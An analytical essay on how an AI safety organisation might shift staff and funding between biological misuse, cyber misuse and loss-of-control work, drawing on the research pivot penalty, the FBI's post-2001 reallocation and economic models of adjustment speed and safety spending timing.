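In the three-class example, the best response to a tripling of cyber risk was to move about 15 of 100 units into cyber. That answer leaves out the adjustment cost, which is the investment wasted in the move, because it assumes that someone who worked on biology last week is equally useful in cyber this week. People who move need time to retrain, and their early work is often weaker. The projects they leave lose experienced people and may stop half-finished, which weakens protection in that area. The organisation has to coordinate the change, and may lose staff and the trust of its partners.

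Retraining alone can cancel the benefit of a reallocation. In the example, moving the 15 units cut the remaining risk from 3.00 to 2.59. If the people who move are only half as effective as established cyber staff in their first year, the same move cuts it only to 2.98. Moving about 8 units would then be better, leaving a risk of 2.94. If the movers are less than a third as effective, the organisation should move nobody that year.

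### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on what people lose by changing subject. It covers 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.7 million US patents, and finds a "pivot penalty": the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work.

The pivot measure tracks how far a researcher has moved by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those its author's papers cited over the previous three years. It equals 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of journal counts, which is a measure of how closely their proportions match. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means the two sets have no journal in common. If a researcher used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally, the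 pivot is 0.5. For patents, the measure uses technology classes instead of journals.

The main measure of impact is whether a paper ranks in the top 5% for citations among papers from the same field and year. By definition, 5% of papers do, so a group with a lower rate is doing worse than average. The pivot penalty appears across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, and has grown over time, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a summary of *Nature*'s editorial on the study.

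The COVID-19 pandemic is the closest parallel to a sudden change in AI risk, because it drew researchers from many fields to one urgent problem. Hill and colleagues identified about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020. They use the term "pivot" for how far an author moved from earlier work, and give examples of one author with a pivot of 0.18 and another with 0.95, almost a complete change of subject. Pandemic papers did well overall, but they did worse the further their authors had moved.

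When an AI company moves staff to a newly urgent risk, their new work might matter more than their old work and still be worse than what specialists would have produced. The penalty for changing fields means that a manager should expect less from each newcomer than from each specialist, and should first move the people whose current work is closest to the new risk. It doesn't imply that only virus researchers should have worked on COVID-19.

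### Doubts about the penalty

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) lists the main concerns an independent evaluator raised about an earlier version of the study. One was that it measured distance by journals instead of fields. Hill and colleagues have largely answered this by repeating the analysis with 154 broad fields in place of 40,225 journals, and they still found a penalty. For patents, they found a penalty at every level of detail, from 9 broad sections to 210,347 narrow subgroups.

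The evaluator's other doubts are harder to settle. Rewards for work in a new area may take longer to arrive, and changes in what journals tend to publish could explain part of the pattern. The evaluator also thought Hill and colleagues had explored the benefits of pivoting too little. For example, someone who moves may bring a useful method to new colleagues, whose papers then collect the citations. In AI safety, the benefit might be preventing an attack, which citation counts would not capture. Hill and colleagues also used stock prices to value about 802,000 patents, and larger pivots did worse by that measure too. But share prices are no better than citations at showing whether a safeguard works.

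Selection is another possible problem, because people who change subject when their old work is going badly might have had weak results later even if they had stayed. Comparing papers from the same person's career removes lasting differences in ability between people, but it can't rule out a temporary decline that caused the move.

Hill and colleagues therefore also studied retractions, where a journal withdraws a published paper. A retraction gives researchers who relied on the paper a reason to move that has little to do with their talent, and the penalty appears here too. Selection could also make the penalty look too small, since people who choose to move probably expect to do better than people whose managers tell them to.

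The patent results are the most relevant to AI companies because, as Hill and colleagues point out, managers often decide what inventors work on. But they mostly concern the chance of exceptional success. Much safety work requires reliable competence, such as keeping a monitor running or updating a filter every week. A newcomer could do this work well with little chance of a breakthrough, so the fall in top papers may overstate the loss.

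The penalty for moving may not be smaller in a young field, even though nobody in it has decades of expertise to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports an admissions penalty for PhD applicants who changed discipline, before they had built the expertise and networks that established scientists give up. Those who enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to have exceptional success in research. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to come from entering the new field, regardless of what the person leaves behind.

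In the same study, the admissions penalty shrank by roughly three quarters when a referee had published in the applicant's new discipline. This evidence is only suggestive, because strong applicants may find such referees more easily, and part of the effect may be on how evaluators see an applicant rather than on how well the applicant works. Still, pairing each person who moves with an experienced colleague in the new area costs little and could help with both.

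### When staying put is worse

When a field changes quickly, staying with the same work can also hurt researchers. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examined researchers' careers during the deep learning revolution, when neural networks with many layers took over much of AI. Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work kept publishing, but their work had less impact, which the paper calls a "rigidity penalty". Most scientists moved a moderate distance from their earlier work, even though impact per author kept rising among those who moved further.

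This finding and the pivot penalty can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In most fields at most times, old expertise keeps its value, so researchers are at a disadvantage when they move away from it. Staying becomes a disadvantage too when a new method makes that expertise obsolete. The studies also cover different populations, and an average across all of science can hide a few fields where the pattern reverses.

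AI safety probably includes both areas where knowledge dates quickly and areas where it lasts. Hacking ability improved so rapidly during 2026 that existing tests became obsolete within months, so an engineer who kept refining them would have fallen behind without changing subject. Knowledge of how viruses spread has not lost value in the same way. The deep learning result also describes a change that succeeded. It leaves out researchers who abandoned their work for a fashionable method that later failed, and a manager deciding whether to follow a new risk doesn't yet know which of these outcomes to expect.

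### Paying scientists to change direction

Grantmakers have to offer researchers a reason to move. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money that takes, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes sets aside money for a narrow topic and calls for proposals on it. In LSE's *scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers described calls on topics such as therapy for opioid abuse and brain tumours in children, worth roughly $2–3 million.

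*How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, from the American Council on Science and Health, explains that Myers compared the language of each call with the abstracts of a scientist's earlier papers to measure how far the call was from the scientist's usual work. Scientists tended to apply for topics close to their own. Myers put a price on this distance by estimating how much more money it would take to attract scientists whose work was further away.

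In the abstract of his 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers wrote that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he described as a qualitatively small change of direction, requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply that the scientist would otherwise expect about $330,000 a year. In the abstract of the published version, Myers says only that the amount is substantial, so the draft's figures are better treated as a rough guide.

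Targeted funding can be worthwhile even at a high price. The draft concluded that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar. The published version is more favourable, and suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, whose better work may more than cover the extra cost. A funder should therefore judge a targeted call by what the winners produce as well as by what it paid them to move.

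AI safety researchers could be cheaper to move than NIH scientists, for two reasons. Many chose the field to reduce risk, so good evidence that the risk has shifted might persuade some to move without extra money. Those who work mainly with computers also have less specialised equipment to replace. Neither difference would make it much cheaper to move a biosecurity researcher who runs a laboratory. Grantmakers may also have to pay more where AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

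### What the FBI's move did to the work left behind

Studies of people who change fields can't show what happens to the work they leave. One unusually well-documented case is the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which moved large numbers of agents from ordinary crime to counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Office of the Inspector General, which audits the Department of Justice (DOJ), and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, both examined the results.

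FBI managers deciding where to cut considered whether anyone else investigated the same crimes, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization*. Drug crime was an obvious candidate because the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already specialised in it. GAO's *FBI Transformation* (2004) reports that the FBI had permanently moved 674 field positions out of drug, white-collar and violent crime, about 550 of them from drugs.

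The FBI shifted far more agents away from traditional crime than it had planned. It formally moved 1,143 positions out of that work between fiscal years 2000 and 2004, but the number of agents actually working on those crimes fell by 2,190, or about a third, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (2005). The FBI had told its field offices to leave no terrorism-related matter unaddressed, so they kept borrowing agents from other work.

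The table shows changes in the number of agents and new cases. The agent total also includes a drug task force that has no row of its own and shrank from 891 agents to 420.

| Type of crime | Agents, 2000 | Agents, 2004 | Change | New cases, 2000 | New cases, 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crime | 1,641 | 1,335 | −19% | 17,402 | 10,463 | −40% |
| Violent crime | 1,257 | 890 | −29% | 32,535 | 17,299 | −47% |
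| Drug trafficking, gangs and major theft | 1,233 | 676 | −45% | 6,473 | 3,025 | −53% |
| Transnational criminal enterprises | 728 | 472 | −35% | 1,206 | 660 | −45% |
| Integrity in government | 744 | 547 | −26% | 2,491 | 1,438 | −42% |
| Civil rights | 162 | 122 | −25% | 2,675 | 1,566 | −41% |
| All traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | −33% | 62,782 | 34,451 | −45% |

In every row, the number of new cases fell by a larger percentage than the number of agents. One explanation is that the remaining agents concentrated on bigger cases, as the FBI said it had done for drugs. If so, the drop in new cases overstates the loss of protection. The number of cases the FBI sent to federal prosecutors fell less, by 27%.

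Making work an official priority did not fully protect it either. Public corruption was the FBI's highest priority outside national security, yet the number of agents working on it and the number of new cases both fell. The FBI later gave the auditors evidence that it had put significantly more resources into investigating corruption in 2005.

If an AI company gave a similar instruction, for example that every sign of loss of control takes precedence, its biology team could lose much of its working time while still looking fully staffed in the budget. The company would have to track how people spend their hours to notice.

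### Whether anyone filled the gap

Other agencies made up part of the difference. Between 2000 and 2004, the FBI sent prosecutors 1,593 fewer drug cases. The DEA sent 243 more and the alcohol, tobacco and firearms agency (ATF) sent 315 more, which together offset about a third of the FBI's drop. The immigration and customs agency sent fewer, and the total number of drug cases from all agencies fell by 10%.

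GAO studied a shorter period and was more cautious, finding the evidence of an effect on federal crime enforcement inconclusive. Between 2001 and 2003, total drug referrals to prosecutors fell by only 2%. White-collar referrals from the FBI fell by 1,610, but other agencies sent 875 more, offsetting a little over half of that drop. Violent crime referrals rose by 29% despite the FBI's cuts, partly because of a nationwide effort to prosecute gangs. GAO also warned that many of the cases reaching prosecutors had begun before the attacks, so the full effect might take years to appear.

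Even the DEA, which already had the right mission, needed time to expand. The combined number of FBI and DEA agents working on drugs fell from about 4,500 to 4,000, and the DEA did not expect new hires to bring it back above the old level until 2005. The DEA spread out its hiring because new agents needed offices, cars, equipment and training. A company that drops some biosecurity work because a government institute could take it over should allow for the same kind of delay.

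In the Inspector General's survey, most local police agencies reported no effect, and only 5–9% reported a negative one, depending on the type of crime. In interviews, however, many officials described heavier caseloads and crimes beyond their resources, expertise or legal authority. Neither source is fully representative, because 1,265 of the 3,514 agencies that received the survey responded, and the auditors deliberately interviewed some agencies that had reported effects.

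The clearest gap was in financial fraud investigations. The FBI cut the number of agents investigating frauds of less than $100,000 against financial institutions from 111 to 20. The Inspector General concluded that no other agency had substantially taken over this work. Local police told the auditors that many of these crimes were going unaddressed.

A federal prosecutor told GAO that the FBI had raised the minimum size of white-collar case it would investigate, and that people appeared to be passing counterfeit cheques for amounts just below the new limit. This is one prosecutor's impression, but it matches the substitution terrorism researchers have found. It is a good reason for companies not to publish exactly which protections they are cutting.

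After the 2008 financial crisis, critics blamed the shift to counterterrorism for leaving the FBI with too few people to investigate mortgage fraud. The 2005 audit supports only part of that criticism. It shows that the FBI had reduced its fraud work and that nobody else had taken it over. But the gap was especially large in small cases, and the FBI had increased its work on corporate fraud, its top priority within financial crime. The audit also can't show how much fraud more agents would have prevented.

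The FBI may still have been right to move agents. Reducing the risk of another mass-casualty attack could have justified leaving many frauds uninvestigated, and neither watchdog tried to measure that benefit. The more useful finding for AI safety is that drug crime still had a specialist agency to investigate it, while small frauds had no substitute for the FBI. An AI company's safety work often has no substitute either, because no outsider can update the biological filters on its private models. Those filters may keep working for months after their builders leave, so the company could mistake a delay in the damage for proof that the cut was safe.

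### What the whole organisation pays

The FBI also had to reorganise the people who stayed. One field office merged its bank robbery, fugitive and cargo theft squads into a single squad the size of one of the old ones. In several large cities, agencies pursued the same gangs without knowing about each other's work. Relations between the FBI and the US Marshals over fugitives were strained. But most of the officials the Inspector General interviewed thought that relations between agencies had improved overall.

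Experts who change fields may not come back when the priority changes again. FBI officials told GAO that experienced agents who left drug work were unlikely to return. An organisation that responds to a false alarm therefore loses more than the months its people spend on the wrong risk. If it moves biologists to cyber and then finds that the risk shifted less than it thought, it may have to rebuild the biology team with less experienced people.

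When a company reassigns staff, some people may resign. Suppose it moves ten people off biology, and two of their colleagues resign because they wanted to keep working on it with them. If each job stays empty for six months and each replacement is half as effective for the next six, the company loses 1.5 person-years of work. If the ten people who moved are half as effective for their first year, it loses another 5. The resignations account for less of the lost work, but they may also take away knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why an old filter blocks a harmless-looking phrase.

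An outside laboratory that has hired staff for a three-year biology project may be reluctant to work again with a funder that ends it after one year. If researchers expect a funder's priorities to change again, they will probably want more money or longer commitments before they change direction, which would raise the price that Myers measured. A comparison of this year's marginal risk reduction therefore leaves out the value of keeping existing promises.

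Management attention is also limited. For each reassignment, managers have to choose the people, agree on new goals and decide what happens to unfinished work, which leaves them less time to respond to the new risk. That lost time is likely to matter most when the danger is rising fastest.

### Which skills transfer between harm classes

Estimating these costs well requires knowing how much of a person's skill still applies after the move. The FBI evidence helps a little. The prosecutor who complained about the loss of white-collar expertise said that the good white-collar agents were now working on cyber crime, so they had apparently kept the use of their general investigative skill. By contrast, several officials who thought that others could replace the FBI's drug agents still valued its informants and intelligence, which were specific to one kind of work.

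Direct evidence from AI safety is scarce. The table below is a judgement based on what each kind of work involves.

| Skill | Where it is useful | What someone has to learn after moving |
|---|---|---|
| Building automated tests of models | All three harm classes | Which results are signs of real danger |
| Training filters and monitors | Both kinds of misuse, and watching AI agents | What dangerous examples look like, and which harmless work resembles them |
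| Computer security | Cyber misuse, containing agents and protecting model weights | How models behave when a control blocks them |
| Alignment training | Loss of control, and refusing dangerous requests | How people disguise harmful requests |
| Virology and laboratory practice | Biological misuse | Most of the technical knowledge for any other class |
| Contacts with specialists and agencies | Mainly the class where the person made them | Whom to trust, and whom to call in an emergency |

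The easiest move is probably from work on cyber misuse to work on loss of control. The configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents is the kind of mistake that security engineers already look for. Engineers who build filters can also move fairly easily, because of the overlap in monitoring that Ngo described. A virologist would have to start almost from scratch in either area.

The distance between someone's current skills and the new work varies more between people than between teams. Suppose a biology team has six machine learning engineers and four biologists. Moving two engineers to cyber would waste less skill than moving two biologists, and the biology team would keep the knowledge that is hardest to replace. Moving all six engineers, however, would leave four biologists who knew what to test for but had nobody to build the tests. The company should work out the smallest mix of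 skills that can keep the old work going before it chooses who moves.

AI tools may shorten retraining, though probably not equally for every skill. In the biology studies described earlier, AI helped novices much more with written plans than with laboratory work. If the same is true of safety staff, AI would help them more with reading, planning and programming than with work that needs manual skill. Both results come from 2025 and involved novices, so experienced staff using current models could learn much faster.

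AI can help newcomers produce work faster without helping them learn faster. An engineer who is new to biology could use AI to produce a long list of dangerous test questions in an afternoon without being able to tell which ones matter. A newcomer to work on loss of control would also be relying on a system whose honesty the team is trying to check. Experienced specialists' time may therefore remain the main limit on how many people a team can absorb, even if AI teaches the basics.

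An organisation can measure its own pivot penalty without waiting for citations. Each month, it could ask newly moved staff to review a set of old cases that specialists have already judged, such as flagged conversations or agent records. If newcomers in their first month catch 50% of the problems that specialists found, and 90% by their fourth, the loss is real but short-lived. If they are still at 50% after four months, the organisation should slow the move or hire specialists instead.

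## Moving fast or moving gradually

Suppose an organisation has decided to move 15 of its 100 units of investment into cyber, as in the earlier example. It could reassign all the affected staff immediately or move a few people a month for a year. Both plans reach the same allocation, but the slower one leaves cyber short of people while the danger is high, and the faster one wastes more skill because specialists can train only so many newcomers at once.

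### The case for speed

If a risk doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. An organisation that sets its budget every January would end the year with a plan made for a risk one-eighth the size. This growth rate is plausible, given AISI's estimate that AI hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months.

Harm may not grow at the same rate as ability, though, and investment doesn't have to grow as fast as the risk. In the formula for the target allocation, each doubling of cyber risk raises the best cyber investment by about 9 units if nothing else changes. An eightfold rise in risk therefore takes it from 24 units to 52, whereas growth in proportion to the risk would take it to 193. An organisation that expects this rise can spread the increase over the year.

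Defences also take time to build. If a filter takes six months and the risk doubles every four, the risk will be 2.8 times as large when the filter is ready as when work on it began. If the organisation first spends four months confirming the shift, the risk will have grown to 5.7 times its original size by the time the filter is ready. This is a good reason to start early, but a weaker reason to move everyone early, because a large team will have little to do until someone has worked out what to build.

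Some opportunities to act are temporary. If downloadable models stay 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, defenders have about that long to find and fix software flaws with a new closed model before every attacker can download a comparable one. A deadline like this justifies moving the people needed for the work, and perhaps nobody else. Any team that wants more staff can claim to face a deadline, so managers should ask when it is and what will become impossible after it.

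### The case for moving gradually

A single bad month may be chance. An organisation that moves all 15 units after each alarm will sometimes have to move them back, while one that starts with 5 units will have another month of data before it moves more. But when the alarm is right, starting with 5 units delays the rest of the move. That delay is hard to justify when the evidence is clear, as it was when GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every run.

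Some moves are hard to reverse, as the FBI found with its drug agents. Lending a machine learning engineer to the cyber team for three months is easy to undo, but closing a biology laboratory isn't. An organisation can therefore make the easily reversed moves at once and take its time over the others. If its budget is growing, it can also hire new people for cyber and leave the biologists where they are.

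The older risks remain, as people who favour a gradual move also point out, but the target allocation already allows for them. In the example, biology keeps 30.6 of its 38 units because its risk hasn't fallen, and moving slowly would only postpone the cut. Moving fast does cause some harm that the target leaves out, because people may leave before they have explained their unfinished work to whoever takes it over. It is sensible for each person to finish this handover before moving.

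Finally, staff need stable plans, since few people start a two-year project if they expect to lose it in six months. But a gradual move can be more unsettling than a quick one. If one person leaves the biology team each month for a year, the others spend the year wondering who is next. A single move, with a promise of no further changes for twelve months, may give people more stability.

### How much of the gap to close each month

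Most of these disagreements are about amounts: how much harm a month of delay does, and how much extra a quick move costs. A simple model weighs one against the other. Each month, the organisation pays

a/2 × (remaining gap)² + c/2 × (amount moved)²

where a measures the harm from having investment in the wrong place and c measures the cost of moving it. The squares mean that doubling the gap, or the number of people who move in one month, quadruples the cost. This is plausible for the gap because an underfunded team first gives up its least useful projects and then has to give up better ones. It is plausible for the move because newcomers compete for the same few mentors.

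The organisation wants the lowest total cost over all future months, and for simplicity the model counts later months as much as this one. Let q/2 × (gap)² be the cost of leaving a gap at the end of this month, including its effect on later months. If the gap is now g and the organisation moves m units, it should choose m to minimise

q/2 × (g − m)² + c/2 × m²

The best policy is m = g × q/(q + c), which always closes the same fraction of the gap. Adding this month's harm to the losses the gap will cause later gives q = a + qc/(q + c), which simplifies to q² − aq − ac = 0.

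| a | c | q | Fraction closed each month | Gap of 15 after one, two and three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | One third | 10, 6.7, 4.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | One half | 7.5, 3.8, 1.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | One half | 7.5, 3.8, 1.9 |

The best speed depends only on the ratio of c to a, so tripling the harm from delay has the same effect as cutting the cost of moving to a third. Better training for newcomers lowers that cost, which is a reason to move faster even if the danger hasn't changed.

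With a at 1 and c at 6, the total cost of closing a 15-unit gap depends on the speed as follows.

| Share of the gap closed each month | Total cost |
|---|---|
| All of it | 675 |
| One half | 263 |
| One third (best) | 225 |
| One fifth | 275 |
| One seventh | 363 |

Speeds fairly near the best one do almost as well, so an organisation doesn't need precise values of a and c. But moving everyone at once costs three times as much as necessary. A manager who compared only this month's costs would choose a speed of one seventh, which costs 62% more than the best policy, because they would count the full cost of moving someone but ignore the benefit in every later month. An organisation that judges each reallocation by its effect on the current year's results could make the same mistake.

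The three-class example gives a rough idea of realistic values. Not moving the 15 units raised the remaining risk by 0.41, and moving them all while newcomers were half as effective wasted 0.39 of the possible benefit. If each period is a year, a and c are then about equal and the formula gives a fraction of 62%, so the organisation should move about 9 of the 15 units in the first year.

### When moving costs take another form

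The advice to close a fixed fraction of the gap depends on the cost of moving rising with the square of the amount moved. If every unit costs the same to move, the organisation should move part of the way at once and then stop. Finance researchers call the range around the target where it is best not to move a no-trade region, as in *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015). For example, suppose a is 1, each unit costs 60 to move and the gap would otherwise last a year. The organisation should move 10 units immediately and leave the last 5, because moving any of those would save less than it costs.

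Other costs are lump sums, the same however many people move. Getting a board's approval, rewriting everyone's responsibilities or fitting out a secure laboratory may cost nearly as much for two people as for twenty. Suppose each move costs 100, and a is still 1. A gap of 5 units causes 12.5 of harm a month, so closing it is worthwhile only if it would otherwise last more than eight months. A gap of 15 causes 112.5 of harm a month, so the organisation should close it completely in one move, immediately, because two stages would cost 200 for the moves alone.

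When the target keeps moving and each move has a lump-sum cost, it is better to wait and then make one large move. Suppose the target for cyber rises by 3 units a month. The best regular schedule is to move 15 units every five months, going 6 units past the current target each time. The organisation then has slightly too much in cyber at the start of each five-month period and slightly too little at the end. This schedule costs an average of 29 a month, compared with 100 for moving 3 units every month.

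Real reallocations combine changes that are best made all at once with changes that are best made gradually. A company might need to create a new cyber team, which it should do in a single reorganisation, and then fill the team over several months at a rate its mentors can handle. People who disagree about speed may be thinking of different parts of the same move.

### Aiming at where the target will be

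The partial-adjustment model above assumes a fixed target. *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) solves the problem for a moving target, using investors whose ideal portfolio keeps changing while every trade costs money. With squared trading costs and no discounting, the formula gives the same fractions as above, one third and one half. But it applies them to the gap between the current portfolio and an "aim portfolio", a weighted average of the ideal portfolio now and the ideal portfolios expected later.

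When a is 1 and c is 6, the current target gets a weight of one third, the next period's target two ninths, the one after that four twenty-sevenths, and so on. On average, the organisation aims two periods ahead, because the people it moves now will still be in their new jobs when the target has changed, and moving them again would cost more.

The difference is large for a risk that grows steadily. Suppose the cyber target rises by 9 units every four months, as it would if cyber risk kept doubling at that rate, and the organisation makes one move in each period. If each move closes a third of the gap to the current target, the organisation will be about 13 units short after a year, and the shortfall will keep growing towards 18. If it instead aims for the target two periods ahead, its first move is a third of 27 units, or 9, and it keeps up with the current target exactly.

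This works only if the growth continues. Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen therefore give more weight to signals that last. In the same example, a signal that never fades gets full weight, one that loses 10% of its strength each period gets 83%, and one that loses half gets 50%. *Optimal Trading Filters and the Value of Predictive Signals* (2026) derives a version for continuous trading, in which a signal that fades as fast as the investor closes the gap gets half weight.

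The release of a downloadable model that is good at hacking signals a lasting increase in risk, since nobody can recall the model. A wave of attacks through one software flaw signals a temporary increase, because companies will install the fix. Both might produce the same number of incidents this month, but the release would justify moving people permanently, while the wave of attacks might justify only some overtime.

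Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen tested their method on 15 commodity futures (contracts to buy or sell goods such as copper and coffee at a later date), using prices from 1996 to early 2009. After trading costs, its return relative to risk was about 20% higher than that of the best strategy that optimised one period at a time. They tested their predictions on the same prices they had fitted them to, which inflates the returns of all the strategies they compared. Investors can also use years of daily prices to estimate how fast a signal fades, and AI safety has no similar data. An organisation can still ask whether the cause of an alarm is likely to exist in a year, which is easier to answer than how large the risk is.

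### When waiting is worth it

Waiting can be valuable if the organisation will soon know more. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a shift is real. Moving loses 10 units of work, which the organisation can't get back, and prevents 4 units of harm a month for the next six months if the shift is real. Moving now has an expected value of 0.6 × 24 − 10 = 4.4, so it looks worthwhile. But if a one-month test would show whether the shift is real, the organisation could wait for the result and move only if it is. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6.

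The extra 1.6 is the option value of waiting. In general, waiting is better when

chance of a false alarm × cost that can't be recovered > chance the shift is real × harm that moving now would prevent during the wait

| Situation | Expected waste from moving now | Expected harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month test, as above | 4.0 | 2.4 | Wait |
| Moving prevents 8 units of harm a month | 4.0 | 4.8 | Move now |
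| The test takes three months | 4.0 | 7.2 | Move now |
| The organisation can recover 70% of the cost after a false alarm | 1.2 | 2.4 | Move now |

The last row is the most useful for a manager, who can't change how dangerous AI is but can often make a move easier to undo. The calculation also assumes that the test gives a clear answer. If the organisation would make the same decision whatever the result, waiting for it has no value.

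In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median estimate of 2038 for the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks this uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. Someone who waits for a firm date is therefore unintentionally limiting themselves to those responses.

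*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a related pattern in how long to delay launching a superintelligence while safety research continues. The best delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate-to-slow rate. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting gains little. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, who may die of other causes during the delay, so his recommended dates don't carry over to a staffing decision. The pattern still applies, with the rate of learning in place of the rate of safety progress. Waiting a month for a decisive test can be sensible, but waiting indefinitely for clarity usually isn't.

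An organisation can also learn by reallocating. In a review of economic models of AI adoption, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, reports that gradual adoption is best when people learn about a technology's risks as time passes, but faster adoption is generally better when they learn by using it. Reallocation probably involves both kinds of learning. More incident reports will arrive whatever the organisation does, but it will find out how quickly its biologists can learn cyber work only by moving a few of them.

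### Models of when to spend on AI safety

Researchers have built a few models specifically for AI safety, but none covers how to divide investment among biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control. They deal with when to spend a fund, or how much computing power to give to safety instead of other uses. Their results are useful here mainly for what they imply about delay and error.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all philanthropic money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research slowly goes out of date, and influence fades faster, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. The funder aims to be as well prepared as possible when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people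 across most intellectual work, arrives at an unknown date.

In most of their scenarios, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The highest rate applied when the median date for AGI was 2030 and making it safe was hard. With a median date of 2050 and the same difficulty, the best rate was about 5%. The probability of success follows an S-shaped curve in this model, so a small effort on a hard problem achieves almost nothing. A funder with little time must spend heavily to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with decades can save up first.

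They also tested a "fire alarm", a period shortly before AGI when the funder knows it is coming. Being able to spend 10% of the money during a six-month alarm raised the model's measure of success by 36%. The best spending rate before the alarm also went up, because last-minute money added to earlier work rather than replacing it.

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose their values and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how poorly it handles research that other people pay for. In the model, spending also can't delay AGI, and its benefits diminish at the same rate every year.

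More than half of the wealth in their estimate of available money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. In their sensitivity test, halving the starting money cut the measure of success from 0.32 to 0.22. A funder who planned to spend gradually and lost the money before spending it would have been worse off than one who had already spent some of it well.

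Later that year, Cook (2022) used the model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken belief about timelines. He compared short timelines, with AGI most likely around 2027, with medium ones, with a median of 2039. If a funder went from being nearly certain of medium timelines to being nearly certain of short ones, and changed its spending to match, its measure of success rose by 40%. The opposite change raised it by 20%. These gains are relative, so a 40% gain would raise a 20% probability of success to 28%.

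When the funder's confidence in either view changed by less than 10 percentage points, switching to the new best schedule gained little or nothing. This supports leaving an allocation alone after minor news, even before counting the cost of changing it. The two large figures are less dependable. They rest on the same guesses, and Cook's commentary appears to contradict his summary by calling overconfidence in short timelines the worse mistake.

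The newest model, from Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), follows one AI company through an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable AI, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. If it keeps this split, there is a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

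Gan then lets the company move computing power from customers to safety research, up to a fixed loss of service. Raising safety research to a constant share of about 15% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57.7%. Spending most of the extra computing power early lowers it to 51.0% with the same loss of service. The early plan starts with more than a third of all computing power in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the advance in capability.

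Spending early works better because safety knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger in every later month. The same share of computing power is also worth less to customers then, because the company has fewer chips and weaker models. The plan doesn't need fine tuning. Using about 26% of computing power for safety until capability has advanced 30% of the way, and 5% after that, lowers the chance to 52.1%.

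Better AI tools could be a reason to postpone safety work until it becomes cheaper, but only if the productivity gain is large. In Gan's main model, the case for spending early on safety relative to customer use can reverse only if safety research becomes more than about 3.2 times as productive over the period, and even that may not be enough. AI has already sped up some safety tasks by more than this, such as finding weaknesses in biological filters, but the threshold applies to safety research as a whole.

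Gan also asks what a company or regulator loses by committing to a plan before it knows how well safety research works. Among plans with constant shares, it loses very little in the ten of 13 tested cases where safety work doesn't make models more capable. The plan chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant plan for each. When safety work also advances capability, the loss can reach 5.9 points, because safety research then takes less away from customers than the company expected, and with better information it could have done more of it.

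The small loss means that uncertainty about how productive safety research will be is a weak excuse for not committing to a plan. A constant plan is still a poor choice, since the front-loaded plan beat it by almost 7 points. Gan assumes the danger instead of estimating it, leaves out how rivals respond, and treats loss of control as the only catastrophe. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, early spending still reduces it to 14%. But a company that put a third of its computing power into control research during a surge in cyberattacks would need a model that included both risks.

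### Which work can wait

An organisation can move fast on some of its work and gradually on the rest. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the philosopher Toby Ord explained why some kinds of work are worth more early and others late. Work on a specific danger suffers from what he calls nearsightedness, because it is hard to see far in advance what work will be useful. Someone might spend ten years on one approach to AI safety and then find that another risk mattered more, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway. It is better to do such work when the danger is close enough to see clearly.

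Ord gives four reasons to do other work sooner. Changing course helps more the earlier it happens. Skills and better management remain useful for years. Recruiting people or raising money lets the organisation do more work later. And some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage has to finish before the next can start, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of its later value, while early work on growth or direction might have ten times as much.

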